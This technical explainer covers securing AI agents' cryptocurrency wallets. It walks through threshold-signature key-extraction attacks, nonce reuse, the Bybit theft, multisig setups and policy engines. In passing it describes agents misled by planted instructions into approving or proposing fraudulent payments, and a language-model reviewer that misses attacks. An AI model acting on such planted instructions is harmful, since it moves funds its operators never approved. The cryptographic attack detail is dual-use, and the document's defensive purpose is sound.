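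Installing Binance's 2023 release would have stopped the theft, even if nobody had thought of combining the three flaws, because that release required proofs that *N* was properly formed. THORChain calls the attack a *zero-day*, one that defenders had no way of knowing about, because nobody had published the combination. Its own team needed two cryptographers, working around the clock with advanced AI models, to reproduce the attack.

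The team had reason to wait because it planned to replace GG20 with a protocol from the DKLs family. In November 2025 it had hired Silence Laboratories to build a version that could identify a signer who caused a failure, with delivery due in the first half of 2026. In the meantime, on 31 March, THORChain suspended its rewards for reporting security flaws because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports.

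### Why the solvency checks acted too late

THORChain has two automatic checks on its vaults. Before signing a transfer, each validator simulates it and refuses to sign if it would leave the vault short. The attacker avoided this check by signing with the complete key, without the validators. The other check compares each vault's expected balance with its balance on the blockchain. If more than 66% of validators find a shortfall above 1%, trading on that blockchain stops.

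The second check worked within minutes, and after about 52 minutes it had halted signing and trading on six blockchains. Validators later stopped the whole network, including membership changes, so the malicious node could not leave. These measures could not stop a thief who no longer needed the network's signatures.

THORChain's second report says the attacker moved everything in one transaction before a halt could take effect. This is hard to reconcile with the first report, which describes several transactions. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) counts losses on at least nine blockchains and quotes the wallet-security specialist Taylor Monahan as saying that the withdrawals took many hours. If so, there was time to save some of the money, but only through a rule enforced by the blockchains themselves.

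Counting failures per validator would have given a much earlier warning, because one node was responsible for far more than its share. THORChain said in its second report that it was adding this kind of monitoring.

### Earlier attacks by one participant

THORChain's library had appeared on a list of vulnerable software in 2021. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes how a participant could steal a key by choosing a malicious identification number. In the earlier example with three shares, the secret was *f*(0) and all arithmetic was modulo 11. A program would refuse to assign anyone the number 0, but a participant who asked for 11 would receive *f*(11) = 7 + 33 = 40, which modulo 11 is 7, the secret.

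The malformed modulus became public in 2023 as part of a group of attacks known as BitForge. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, describe four ways for a single dishonest party to extract a key:

| Attack | Target | Signatures needed | How the key leaks | Do signatures fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by 1M Cuts | GG18 and GG20 with large masks | About a million for each other party | The attacker guesses a remainder, and the signature is valid only if he is right | Yes |
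| Broken Record | Software based on Lindell17, a protocol for two signers | 256 | Each success or failure reveals one bit | Yes |
| 6ix1een | GG18 and GG20 with smaller masks | 16 | The attacker reads each remainder directly | No |
| Zero Proof | BitGo's own protocol, which had no zero-knowledge proofs | 1 | An invalid encrypted number reveals the whole share | No |

The researchers, who work at the custody technology company Fireblocks, tried two of these attacks on real services using their own accounts. They extracted a key from the wallet company ZenGo after 256 signatures and one from BitGo after a single signature. The figure of a million is rough, as Fireblocks (2023) put the number of failed signatures for the slowest attack at 200,000 to 10 million for two parties, depending on the variant.

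The table also shows the risk of repairing only the masks in THORChain's software. GG20 reduced the size of its masks in 2021 to fix a different leak, and THORChain has now done the same. A smaller mask is easier to hide properly in the accompanying proof, but if the software still accepts a malformed modulus and a false range proof, the attacker can read the remainders directly, as in 6ix1een. THORChain's claim that fixing any one of the three flaws would have broken the attack therefore overstates the value of the mask repair, which on its own would have closed one route of attack and opened another.

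An operator's own signers are less exposed to a malformed modulus than THORChain's validators, who are strangers to one another. If the agent's server was sound when the parties created the key, an attacker who breaks in later usually can't introduce a malformed modulus until the parties next replace their key material. The Broken Record attack doesn't need a malformed modulus. It exploits signers that continue after an invalid signature, which most of the software allowed even though Lindell17 requires them to stop.

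A second set of attacks from 2023, TSSHOCK, exploited zero-knowledge proofs that were included but badly implemented. During key generation, each party publishes numbers for later range proofs and proves that they are well formed. A cheating party has a 50% chance of passing one run of this proof, so the parties should repeat it at least 80 times. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that some libraries used too few repetitions, or replaced them with one run and a larger challenge, which still left a cheating party with a realistic chance of passing.

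Other libraries, including Binance's and THORChain's, had a subtler flaw in how they computed the challenges. They joined a list of numbers into one string and hashed it, so different lists could produce the same challenges. If the separator is a dash, for example, the string "5-5-5" could stand for "5" followed by "5-5", or for "5-5" followed by "5". A dishonest party could see the challenges first and then choose which list to claim. Nguyen and colleagues list nine affected libraries, and in eight of them one dishonest party could recover a key.

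One participant can also make a key unusable. In the three-share example, each party chose a straight line, so any two shares determined the key. If party 1 secretly adds *z*² to its line, the shares become 0, 6 and 3. Combining the shares of parties 1 and 3 with their weights then gives 0·7 + 3·5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11 instead of the correct 7. Signing now takes three parties, and a *z*³ term would require four when only three exist. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* reports that ten implementations allowed this, including the reference version of FROST. An implementation can prevent it by checking how many values each party publishes about its polynomial, because a polynomial with more terms needs more values. Producing a test signature with every permitted combination of signers before depositing any money would also expose the problem.

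### Using a nonce twice

A repeated nonce exposes an ECDSA key without any dishonest participant. Two signatures made with the same *k* also have the same *r*, which anyone can see on the blockchain. If the hashes are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the two signatures satisfy

*s*₁·*k* = *m*₁ + *r*·*x*

*s*₂·*k* = *m*₂ + *r*·*x*

Subtracting one from the other removes the key *x*, which leaves *k* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂). Either equation then gives *x*.

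In a small example modulo 11, a signer with private key *x* = 7 uses the nonce *k* = 3 twice, with *r* = 5. The hashes 2 and 6 produce the signatures 5 and 10. An observer can recover the nonce by computing (2 − 6)/(5 − 10) = 4/5. Dividing by 5 means multiplying by 9 modulo 11, so *k* is 36, or 3 modulo 11. The private key is then (5·3 − 2)/5 = 13·9 = 117, which is 7 modulo 11.

Kudelski Security's *Polynonce* shows how to recover a key even from nonces that differ, if they follow certain mathematical relations. While searching the blockchain for vulnerable wallets, Kudelski's researchers found evidence that someone had already drained some of them with a different attack.

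A presignature contains a nonce, so this danger applies to it too. Suppose an agent's payment is stuck because the network fee was too low, and the agent requests the same payment with a higher fee. The two transactions have different hashes, so if the signers use the same presignature for both, they reveal the key. Each signer should therefore record a presignature as used, in storage that survives a crash, *before* it sends out its part of the signature. If signing then fails, the signer should discard the presignature and take a new one.

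Presignatures also make it more dangerous to accept a bare hash. Dfns' *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched* describes how an attacker can exploit the combination. The presignature fixes *R* in advance, so an attacker who knows *R* can calculate a number that is not the hash of any real transaction, have the signers sign it, and convert the result into a valid signature on a transaction nobody approved. A co-signer must already require the full transaction to enforce its policy, and this requirement also blocks the forgery.

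Operators who run many agents may also derive all their addresses from one master key by adding a different public number to it for each address. The cryptographers Jens Groth and Victor Shoup identified an attack on systems that combine this method with presignatures, and Rebekah (2022) explains it in *Threshold ECDSA with additive key derivation and presignatures*. Software that offers both features needs a specific defence against this attack.

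### Does a newer protocol solve the problem?

Defenders of threshold signing reply that most of these thefts and demonstrations involved outdated protocols. Peterson says the cryptographers who designed GG18 and GG20 now direct developers to CGGMP21. Arik Galansky, one of the BitForge researchers, has listed the older protocols as unfit for use. But Monahan thinks nobody should use threshold ECDSA for real funds.

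The CGGMP21 and DKLs protocols both address the flaw that THORChain's attacker started from. CGGMP21 requires proofs that the Paillier modulus is well formed, and DKLs doesn't use a Paillier modulus. THORChain's Solana funds were not exposed to this attack because their transactions are signed with a simpler scheme.

But DKLs can also leak secrets through failed rounds. Since oblivious transfers are slow, the parties run a few once and extend them into many fast ones. One party checks the other for cheating, and whether the check passes depends partly on the checking party's secrets, so a cheat learns a few bits from each result. With the parameters in the research papers, one run reveals too little to matter. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* describes software that reused the original transfers after a failed check, which let a cheat repeat the attack until they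 recovered the nonce and then the key. The developers could have prevented this by discarding the setup and excluding the cheat, but the papers did not state this clearly.

A more recent example is NEAR One, which develops software for the NEAR blockchain. Peterson rates NEAR as safe from the attacks on GG20 because its threshold protocol has a different basis. To improve performance, NEAR One (2026) implemented another protocol, which it calls Robust ECDSA. Trail of Bits' February review, *NEAR One Robust ECDSA* (2026), found ten issues in that code. The two most serious allowed *split-view* attacks, in which a dishonest participant sends different values to different signers in the same session and can extract the secret key. One is a standard attack and needs 3*t* + 2 signers, where *t* is the number of dishonest signers the protocol should tolerate. The other was new and needs 2*t* +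 3. The review also found that the code did not erase presignature data.

Moving to a newer protocol is still worthwhile because it removes a family of attacks that criminals now know how to use. However, people have had less time to find mistakes in the new code, and reusing a nonce is unsafe under any protocol.

### What to check before funding the account

1. *Protocol and version.* The operator needs the name of the protocol and the exact release of the library, and should compare both with published advisories. If the supplier maintains its own copy, it should be able to account for every security fix in the original since the copy was made. An old protocol with current fixes can be safer than its age suggests. Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* explains that its Bitcoin service, tBTC, used GG18 and Binance's library, as many others did. The developers repaired their copy in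 2023, and Trail of Bits' *Thesis BitForge Remediation Security Assessment* (2023) examined the repair. Peterson found no known weakness there in May 2026, when the service held about $450 million.

2. *Required proofs.* For a protocol with Paillier encryption, the software must verify that each modulus has exactly two prime factors and that neither is small. These are separate proofs. A party could truthfully show that it knows two factors of 1,155, namely 33 and 35, although neither is prime. The supplier should have automated tests that submit a malformed modulus, *Z* = 1, an overlong polynomial and an identification number equivalent to zero, and the software should reject all of them.

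3. *Action after failed rounds.* Unlimited automatic retries gave THORChain's attacker most of what he needed. The co-signer should count failures, stop well before sixteen and alert a person. With several signers, it also has to know whom to exclude. Circle's *Robust Thresholds ECDSA Signatures for Identifying Misbehaving Signers in Real-Time* (2023) presents software that lets outside observers identify the culprit. A strict limit has a cost, since an intruder can halt payments by causing failures. For an agent's wallet, a halt is usually cheaper than a stolen key. The limit does nothing against an attack such as 6ix1een, in which every signature succeeds.

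4. *Presignature deletion.* The supplier should show what happens if a signer crashes just after it sends its part of a signature. The presignature must be unusable when the signer restarts. Restoring an old backup can bring used presignatures back, so the recovery procedure has to delete them.

5. *Independent operators.* A threshold counts machines, but an attacker counts the separate break-ins he needs. On NEAR's main network, according to the cryptography blogger alinush (2026), any five of eight shares are enough to sign. He also points to a flaw that an earlier review had found in the project's release process, which could have let an attacker publish a malicious version of the signing program. If every operator installs such a version, one break-in is enough. Operators can reduce this risk by updating at different times and by building the program themselves from reviewed code.

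6. *Audit scope.* "Audited" means little without the date, the exact version and the parts that the auditors examined. Trail of Bits reviewed NEAR One's work four times in a year. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One MPC Chain Signatures* (2025) found 15 issues, several of them in how nodes identify each other and store secrets. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One PedPop+* (2025) covered key generation and found that the code did not delete temporary secrets. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One Confidential Key Derivation* (2025) found that a malicious coordinator could control a derived key. The review of Robust ECDSA brought the total to 46 issues, and a customer who had read only one of the four reports would have missed most of them. Similarly, Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard Security Assessment* (2024) covers a DKLs library by the company that THORChain hired, but the review took place two years before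 THORChain commissioned its custom version, which needs a review of its own.

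## Requiring several signatures on the blockchain

THORChain's attacker could compute a vault's key because threshold signers have to exchange numbers that depend on their secret shares. In a multisig, each signer has its own complete key and sends only finished signatures, which the blockchain counts. A flaw in one signer's software can therefore expose that signer's key, but not the others.

The blockchain checks only who signed, not whether they understood what they were signing. In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion through a transaction with three valid signatures, because a website had shown the signers a different transaction.

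### How Bitcoin counts signatures

Bitcoin has no accounts with balances. Funds sit in separate amounts called outputs, and each output has a short program, or script, that determines what a spender must supply. If A, B and C are public keys, the older form of a 2-of-3 script is

2 A B C 3 CHECKMULTISIG

Wuille, Nick and Towns (2020), in *BIP 342*, replaced this with a running count for outputs that use Taproot, the upgrade that brought Schnorr signatures to Bitcoin:

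A CHECKSIG B CHECKSIGADD C CHECKSIGADD 2 NUMEQUAL

The spender supplies either a signature or an empty placeholder for each key. If A and C sign, the count is 1 after A, stays at 1 after B, and reaches 2 after C, so the script succeeds. An incorrect signature makes the script fail, and so does a third valid one, because the count must be exactly 2. The script needs no nonce, since nobody can spend the same output twice. The keys in the script are also permanent, so replacing a signer means moving the funds to a new output.

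### How a Safe account checks approvals

An ordinary Ethereum account has only one key, so a multisig there has to be a smart account. Safe is a widely used one. It consists of contracts on the blockchain and a website, Safe{Wallet}, where people prepare and sign transactions. According to the documentation of the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the contract stores a list of *owners*, who are the signers, and a *threshold*, the number of owners who must approve. A payment goes through these steps:

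1. Someone fills in the transaction's fields, including the recipient, the amount of ether, the data for any contract it calls, and a nonce that the account can use only once.

2. Software hashes these fields together with the account's address and the number of the blockchain, so that a signature for one account is useless on another.

3. Each owner signs the hash. This costs no fee, because the signatures stay off the blockchain for now, usually on a server that Safe{Wallet} runs.

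4. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can submit them with the fields and pay the fee.

5. The contract computes the hash again from the submitted fields. It checks that each signature is valid and comes from a current owner, and that the threshold is met. The signatures must be in order of the owners' addresses, which makes it easy to detect an owner who appears twice. If a check fails, the call reverts.

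As with any signed transaction, an owner who changes their mind after step 3 can be sure the signature is void only once the account has executed another transaction with the same nonce.

The owners can also authorise a *module*, another contract that can move funds without their signatures, for example to pay an agent a fixed allowance. A harmful module bypasses the signature threshold, so approving one deserves as much care as replacing an owner.

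### Multisig compared with threshold signing

A multisig transaction on Ethereum permanently records which owners approved it, so investigators can see whose keys a thief used. A threshold signature looks the same whoever took part. Criminals can also read the multisig record to learn which keys to target.

Replacing a signer is cleaner in a Safe account than with threshold signing. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the owners approve a transaction that changes the list of owners, the address stays the same, and the contract emits a public notice. The former owner's key stops working at once. Threshold signers can also replace their shares without changing the address, but the old shares still determine the same key, so if enough former holders kept copies, they could sign together years later.

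Threshold signing is usually cheaper, because a multisig transaction includes every signature and its fee covers the work of checking them. It also works on more blockchains, since each blockchain needs its own kind of multisig. Aptos, for instance, has a multisig account whose owners can be replaced without changing its key, as well as an older scheme built into its ordinary accounts. With multisig, an agent that trades on several networks may therefore need a different account and procedure for each.

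A bug in a multisig contract can expose the funds even if no one steals a key. Threshold signing avoids that danger but adds the kind of protocol flaws found in THORChain. The two methods can also be combined, because an owner of a Safe account can be a hardware wallet, a threshold-signing wallet or another smart account, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation.

### MuSig2: several keys, one signature

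MuSig2 gives Bitcoin users some of the benefits of both multisig and threshold signing. *BIP 327* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022) specifies it as an *n*-of-*n* scheme, so every signer has to take part. Each signer creates an ordinary key alone. Software combines the public keys into one group key, and the signers later produce one Schnorr signature for it. An observer can't distinguish the result from a payment by a single signer, and the fee does not rise with the number of signers.

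MuSig2 gives each key a coefficient, usually a hash that depends on the whole list of keys. This stops the last signer to announce a key from choosing one that cancels out the others. Suppose, using the same small numbers as the threshold signing example, that two signers have private keys 3 and 5. Their public keys are 2³ = 8 and 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. If the coefficients are 4 and 1, the group key is 8⁴·9, which is 18 modulo 23.

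To sign, they choose the nonces 4 and 9, so *R* is 4 as before. If the challenge is again 3, the first signer computes 4 + 3·4·3 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11, and the second computes 9 + 3·1·5 = 24, which is 2. The signature is 7 + 2 = 9, and it passes the usual check because 2⁹ and 4·18³ are both 6 modulo 23. The real protocol gives each signer two nonces, as FROST does, and takes two rounds, the first of which can take place before the message is chosen. Here too, using a nonce twice reveals the signer's key.

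Unlike threshold signing, MuSig2 needs no joint key generation. But if someone mistakenly sets up two signing devices from the same backup phrase, both devices hold the same key, and MuSig2 combines the duplicates without reporting an error. A thief then has to break into only one device. Nick and colleagues suggest that an application for a single owner should reject duplicate keys.

Requiring everyone to sign is awkward for a company that wants a spare key. To avoid this, Wuille and colleagues describe an output that lists several alternative keys, one for each permitted group of signers. A 2-of-3 account would have a combined key for each of the three possible pairs. According to Bitcoin Optech, a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, the widely used signing library libsecp256k1 added MuSig2 only in 2024.

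### Three roles for the agent

The operator has to decide whether the agent gets one of the keys. Safe offers a role for *proposers*, who can prepare transactions but can't sign them. An attacker who takes over a proposing agent can hold back genuine payments. The attacker can also fill the queue with fraudulent ones, but still has to deceive enough owners into signing them to meet the threshold.

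An agent can also be one of the owners, which is easy to do by accident. In Safe's guide to human approval of an agent's transactions, the agent creates an account and adds two people as signers, with a threshold of two. The agent is then the third owner, so its signature and one person's are enough to approve a transaction. An attacker who takes over the agent needs to deceive only one of the two people.

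Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* goes further, with two agents and two people as signers and a threshold of two signatures. The two agents can therefore approve payments without a person. They can also change the list of owners, so an attacker who controls both can remove the people from the account. If the agents are copies of each other, one planted instruction could lead both to approve a bad payment. Safe's guide suggests human signers as a way to keep the account working, and at a threshold of two they add less security than a reader might expect. Raising the threshold to three would guarantee that at least one person signs every transaction.

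A third option is to give the agent a separate account with a small balance, or an allowance from the main account, but no authority over the main account. The operator can then accept the agent as the separate account's only signer, which Safe's *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account* generally discourages.

| Role | What an attacker who takes over the agent can do | What still stands in his way |
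|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Submit fraudulent requests and withhold real ones | The full quorum of owners |
| One owner in a 2-of-3 account | Supply one of the two approvals | One other owner |
| Holder of a separate limited account | Take everything in that account, or the allowance as it renews | The main account's owners, unless refills are automatic |

A misdirected agent can do the same things, although it is less likely to do so systematically. For an agent that makes many small payments, the best combination seems to be a limited account for those payments and the proposer role for everything else. Safe rates human approval as the most secure of its arrangements but not the fastest, and says an agent with a spending limit can transact quickly with "a good amount of security".

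### How much protection a quorum adds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three signers has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. An attacker needs two of them. The chance that he gets at least two is

3·0.05²·0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

which is about a seventh of the risk with a single key. But signers often share a wallet website, an employer or a brand of device. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that compromises all of them at once, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98·0.00725, or about 2.7%. Nearly three quarters of the remaining risk then comes from the shared cause.

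A quorum also has to be available. If each signer is unreachable 10% of the time, independently, at least two of the three are missing 3·0.1²·0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time, and the account can't pay. The same assumptions give these figures for other arrangements:

| Quorum | Theft, independent causes only | Theft, with the shared cause | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
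| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Going from three signers to five makes an independent theft six times less likely, but the total risk falls only from 2.7% to 2.1%, so the operator would do better to look for whatever the signers have in common. The 2-of-2 account blocks payments most often and can also fail permanently. Safe warns that an account that needs every owner's signature may lock if one owner loses a key.

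Making the agent an owner increases the risk. If an attacker has the agent's key in a 2-of-3 account, he needs only one of the other two signers, and his chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is nearly twice the 5% risk of a single key held by one person. If the agent only proposes transactions and three people hold the keys, the risk stays at 0.725%.

### The Bybit theft of 21 February 2025

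Bybit kept much of its ether in a Safe account that served as a *cold wallet*, a wallet whose keys stay offline. The thieves, whom investigators identify as a North Korean state group known as Lazarus or TraderTraitor, attacked the website and never stole the keys.

*Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic based on several investigations, dates the break-in to 4 February, when a Safe{Wallet} developer ran a malicious Python program. The attackers then hijacked the developer's AWS session tokens, according to Safe's preliminary findings, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). These tokens are temporary credentials issued after a login, so the attackers did not have to pass the multi-factor check themselves. By 19 February they had altered a script in the cloud storage from which visitors' browsers loaded the website.

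The security firm Sygnia found that the code added to the script ran only for Bybit's account and one other, so the script behaved normally for everyone else. The second account probably belonged to the attackers, who may have used it for testing. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes Sygnia, whose interim report Bybit published.

On 21 February, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to another of the exchange's wallets. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the altered script saved a copy of the transaction, replaced the important fields, and sent the changed version to the signer's wallet. After the signer approved it, the script put the original fields back beside the new signature, so the website still showed the next signer the intended transfer.

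CertiK relays the same account from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, that the website showed a legitimate transaction while malicious data was being sent to the Ledger hardware wallet. It is less clear what the hardware wallets displayed. Rivas and colleagues signed similar transactions on other equipment to find out. Some devices showed the individual fields, with the contract data as a long string of hexadecimal digits. A device that didn't support that format would have required blind signing. Communications of the ACM relays the view that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device.

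The signed transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens. Its data began with a9059cbb, the same code as in the weather-data company's payment. The decisive change was in the *operation* field, which the script had changed from 0 to 1. With 0, the account makes an ordinary call, and the other contract's code can change only that contract's records. With 1, the account makes a *delegatecall*, which runs the other contract's code as if it were the account's own, so that code can overwrite the account's stored data.

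A Safe account stores very little code. Slot 0, the first position in its storage, contains the address of a shared contract with all the rules about owners and thresholds, and the account runs whatever code is at that address. The attackers had written a contract whose "transfer" function moved no tokens and instead copied the address in the recipient field into slot 0. That address belonged to their second contract, so the account then ran the attackers' code, and the owners' signatures no longer mattered.

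Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of six signers had approved the transaction, and that the attackers emptied the account within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes on Ethereum. Rivas and colleagues count 401,347 ether among the stolen assets. Sygnia reports that the attackers replaced the altered script with a clean one two minutes after the malicious transaction.

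A week later, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement from the Safe{Wallet} team. The team confirmed that the attackers got in through a compromised developer machine, and said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the contracts or the website's source code. Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Each company had an interest in its half of this conclusion, but the evidence for it doesn't depend on trusting either one. A public web archive had saved the altered script, and Sygnia found copies in the browsers of all the computers that Bybit used to sign.

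This detail affects which defences would have worked. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written before Sygnia published its findings, assumed that malware had infected the signers' devices and recommended dedicated signing computers. Those are worth having, but at Bybit even a clean computer would have loaded the same altered page. The website was a shared cause of failure, like the one in the illustrative calculation, so adding signers would not have helped if they had all used it, and neither would splitting each key with threshold signing.

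Trail of Bits sees the same pattern in earlier thefts from the exchange WazirX ($230 million) and the lending platform Radiant Capital ($50 million), where the attackers also targeted people and procedures rather than the contract code. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* argues that a multisig is still a single point of control, even though several people guard it, because the same signatures that approve a routine payment can also replace the account's program, and a malicious action can take effect as soon as the last signature arrives.

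Bybit could have removed some of that power. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler contract, able only to transfer ether and tokens and with no delegatecall, would have met the exchange's needs. A Safe account can also have a *guard*, a contract that checks each transaction the account's owners have approved. A guard that refused delegatecalls would have blocked this one.

### What a signer should check

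A human signer adds protection only by checking something that the agent and the wallet website can't both falsify. The Bybit theft suggests the following procedure:

1. *Decode the transaction on a second device.* The signer reads the recipient, amount, contract data, operation and nonce with software that doesn't come from the wallet website. For the weather-data company's payment, the recipient field should contain the token's contract, the data should contain the supplier's address and 990,206,452, and the operation should be 0.

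2. *Compare the contents with the original order.* The supplier's address should come from the company's own records and the amount from the invoice, not from the agent's summary.

3. *Compare the hashes.* The second device computes the hash from the decoded fields, and the signer checks it against the one on the hardware wallet before approving. QuillAudits lists three hashes that the signer may see: a *domain hash* for the blockchain and the account, a *message hash* for the transaction's fields, and the *SafeTxHash* that combines them.

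4. *Simulate the transaction.* The simulation should use exactly the fields that produced the matching hash. It would show an unexpected change in the account's storage, as well as any missing or extra transfer.

5. *Refuse anything unreadable.* If the signer can't explain every field, the request goes back. A delegatecall to an unfamiliar contract is reason enough to refuse.

Step 3 would very probably have stopped the Bybit theft. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Safe's server had received the original transaction with signatures that didn't match it. A verification tool that read the server's copy would have computed the genuine transfer's hash, which differed from the one the hardware wallet was about to sign. Safe has since changed its server to reject proposals whose signatures don't match their content.

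The comparison has to cover the whole hash. Many people check only the first and last few characters of a long code, but an attacker can vary an unimportant field until those characters match. Matching eight hexadecimal characters takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is not many for a computer.

Matching hashes prove only that the signer is looking at the transaction the device will sign. If a compromised agent openly proposes a payment to a thief, every hash will match, and only steps 2 and 4 can catch it. Reading the fields may not stop an attack either. Bybit had made a delegatecall on 14 January to move another token, so a signer who noticed the 1 in the operation field might have remembered that and continued.

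Checking a transaction is easier if the agent has already proposed it, because even the first human signer can then compare what the device shows with a separate copy. Verification tools usually fetch that copy from Safe's server, which has no record of a transaction until somebody proposes it. A person who proposes and signs at the same time therefore has to enter the details by hand.

### When the agent asks too often

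These checks take a few minutes each, and an agent can produce requests far faster. If it requests 200 payments a day and each check takes three minutes, a signer would spend ten hours a day checking them, and a 2-of-3 account needs two signers to do this. In practice they would start approving requests without looking. Each approval would still count towards the quorum, so an attacker could hide one bad request among many ordinary ones.

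Most of the coding sessions recorded in the router study by Liu and colleagues ran without any approvals, which is some indirect evidence that people give up on constant approvals. However, those users were writing software, not approving payments, and some may have switched off the prompts for good reasons. The Bybit signers approved what they took for a routine transfer, but the forensic findings don't show that they were tired or had too many requests.

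The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. The wallet provider MetaMask recommends a "Guard Mode" for agents, in which fixed rules handle ordinary transactions and the owner approves only the exceptions. If such rules covered 196 of the 200 daily payments, each signer would have four requests to check, which would take twelve minutes. This works only if the rules are strict enough that nobody needs to check the other 196, and if the agent can't change them.

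The operator should also limit how many requests the agent can have waiting at once. A sudden rise in requests may mean that the agent is malfunctioning or that someone else is using its access, so it is safer to pause the queue and investigate than to ask the signers to work faster.

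## Writing the limits that the signer enforces

If fixed rules approve 196 of an agent's 200 daily payments without human review, those rules determine how much a misdirected agent can lose. Most of the rules run in a *policy engine*, a program that checks each request against them before the signer acts. A smart account's code can also enforce some of the rules, even if an attacker controls the policy engine.

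Suppose the weather-data company keeps $50,000 in its agent's account. Its policy might look like this:

| Rule | Setting | Can the account's code enforce it? | What needs an off-chain engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | $1,000 | Yes | Comparing the amount with the invoice |
| Amount per period | $5,000 an hour | Yes, if the code keeps a running total | One total across several blockchains |
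| Recipients | Suppliers on file | Yes | Confirming that an address belongs to the supplier |
| Contracts and functions | Only the transfer function of one token | Yes | Simulating an unfamiliar call |
| Price tolerance, if the agent trades | At most 1% below an independent price | Yes, given a minimum or a price source on the blockchain | Working out the minimum from outside prices |
| Expiry | End of the month | Yes, using the block's timestamp | Dropping requests that have waited too long for a signature |

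With these settings, the agent could not pay ten times the amount due on the 990-dollar invoice, and the hourly limit would stop it after it had paid the invoice five times.

A policy engine can weaken such rules by the way it combines them. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source engine for agents that applies eight checks to each request. The engine skips the recipient check when the list of allowed recipients is empty, so an administrator who deletes the last supplier allows payments to anyone. It would be safer for an empty list to allow nobody. An agent can also have several policies, and the engine approves a payment that satisfies any one of them, so a forgotten emergency policy with a higher limit overrides the everyday one. The engine also keeps a separate limit for each token and does not convert between them, so an agent that may spend $5,000 an hour in each of two dollar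 tokens may spend $10,000 an hour in total.

### Checking before signing and checking during execution

If the rules are in the account's code, the operator has to trust that code, anyone who can change it, and whoever supplies any prices it uses. With an off-chain engine, the operator also has to trust the engine's program, the machine it runs on and its administrators. The engine cannot restrain anyone who can get a signature without going through it, so Wang explicitly assumes that every signing request passes through the engine.

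A simulation shows what a transaction would do now, but the transaction executes later, when prices or even a contract's code may have changed. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this *state drift*. For example, some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. An attacker who controls such a token can set the fee to zero during the simulation, then raise it to 90% before the payment executes.

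Ghosh's system closes this gap in four steps:

1. A guard, separate from the agent, simulates the transaction and lists the changes in the wallet's balances.

2. A *solver*, a program that searches for counterexamples, looks for any price within 0.5% of a reference price at which the transaction would break the policy. If it finds one, the guard refuses.

3. The guard turns the simulated result into conditions. For a trade, the wallet might have to receive at least 99% of the ether in the simulation. For a payment, the supplier has to receive the full amount.

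4. The smart account executes the transaction and checks these conditions in a single step. If one fails, everything reverts.

Ghosh tested the system on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios. Fifty of the harmful ones depended on a change after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50, and a list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients missed 40. With the full system, 40 of these transactions reverted and the other ten executed but gained the attacker nothing. The extra checks use about 41,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Ghosh estimates that this costs between $0.10 and $3.08, depending on how busy the network is.

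A trade normally includes a minimum price, but the agent's software sets it, and in several of the scenarios a misled agent set it to zero. The guard therefore has to calculate the minimum itself. The tolerance can also lose money, because anyone who can read the pending transaction may be able to push the price almost to the limit. With a 1% tolerance, a $5,000 trade can lose about $50 this way.

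A second language model is a weaker substitute for these checks. In a subset of 120 scenarios, a Claude model that reviewed each transaction prevented 58.3% of the attacks, and showing it the simulation did not improve that rate. With the simulation, it caught more fake exchanges but approved all five attacks in which someone later replaced an exchange's code, compared with two of the five without it. Five cases are few, but the simulation plausibly misled the model, because it showed a harmless trade.

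### Session keys and the standards behind them

A *session key* lets a smart account enforce several of these rules on the blockchain. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent the session key, which the account accepts only for stated actions, amounts and times. A thief who copies the session key gets only that limited authority, and the owner can cancel the key.

ERC-4337, a standard in use on Ethereum since 2023, lets an account define which signatures it accepts. The agent's software signs a request called a *user operation*, and a service called a bundler submits it in an ordinary transaction. A shared contract then runs the account's validation code, which can apply different rules to the owner's key and the agent's. Ghosh suggests that this code could also reject any request from the agent that omits the guard's conditions.

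An ordinary account can gain similar abilities through EIP-7702, but the account's original private key still overrides any rules, so the agent should have only a session key.

Two further standards cover the permissions themselves. Under ERC-7710, the owner signs a *delegation* that lets another key act for the account, and attaches restrictions called *caveats*. A manager contract runs each caveat's code before and after every action, and the action reverts if any caveat fails. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application requests such a permission from a wallet. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists EIP-7702 as final in November 2026 but ERC-7710 and ERC-7715 as drafts.

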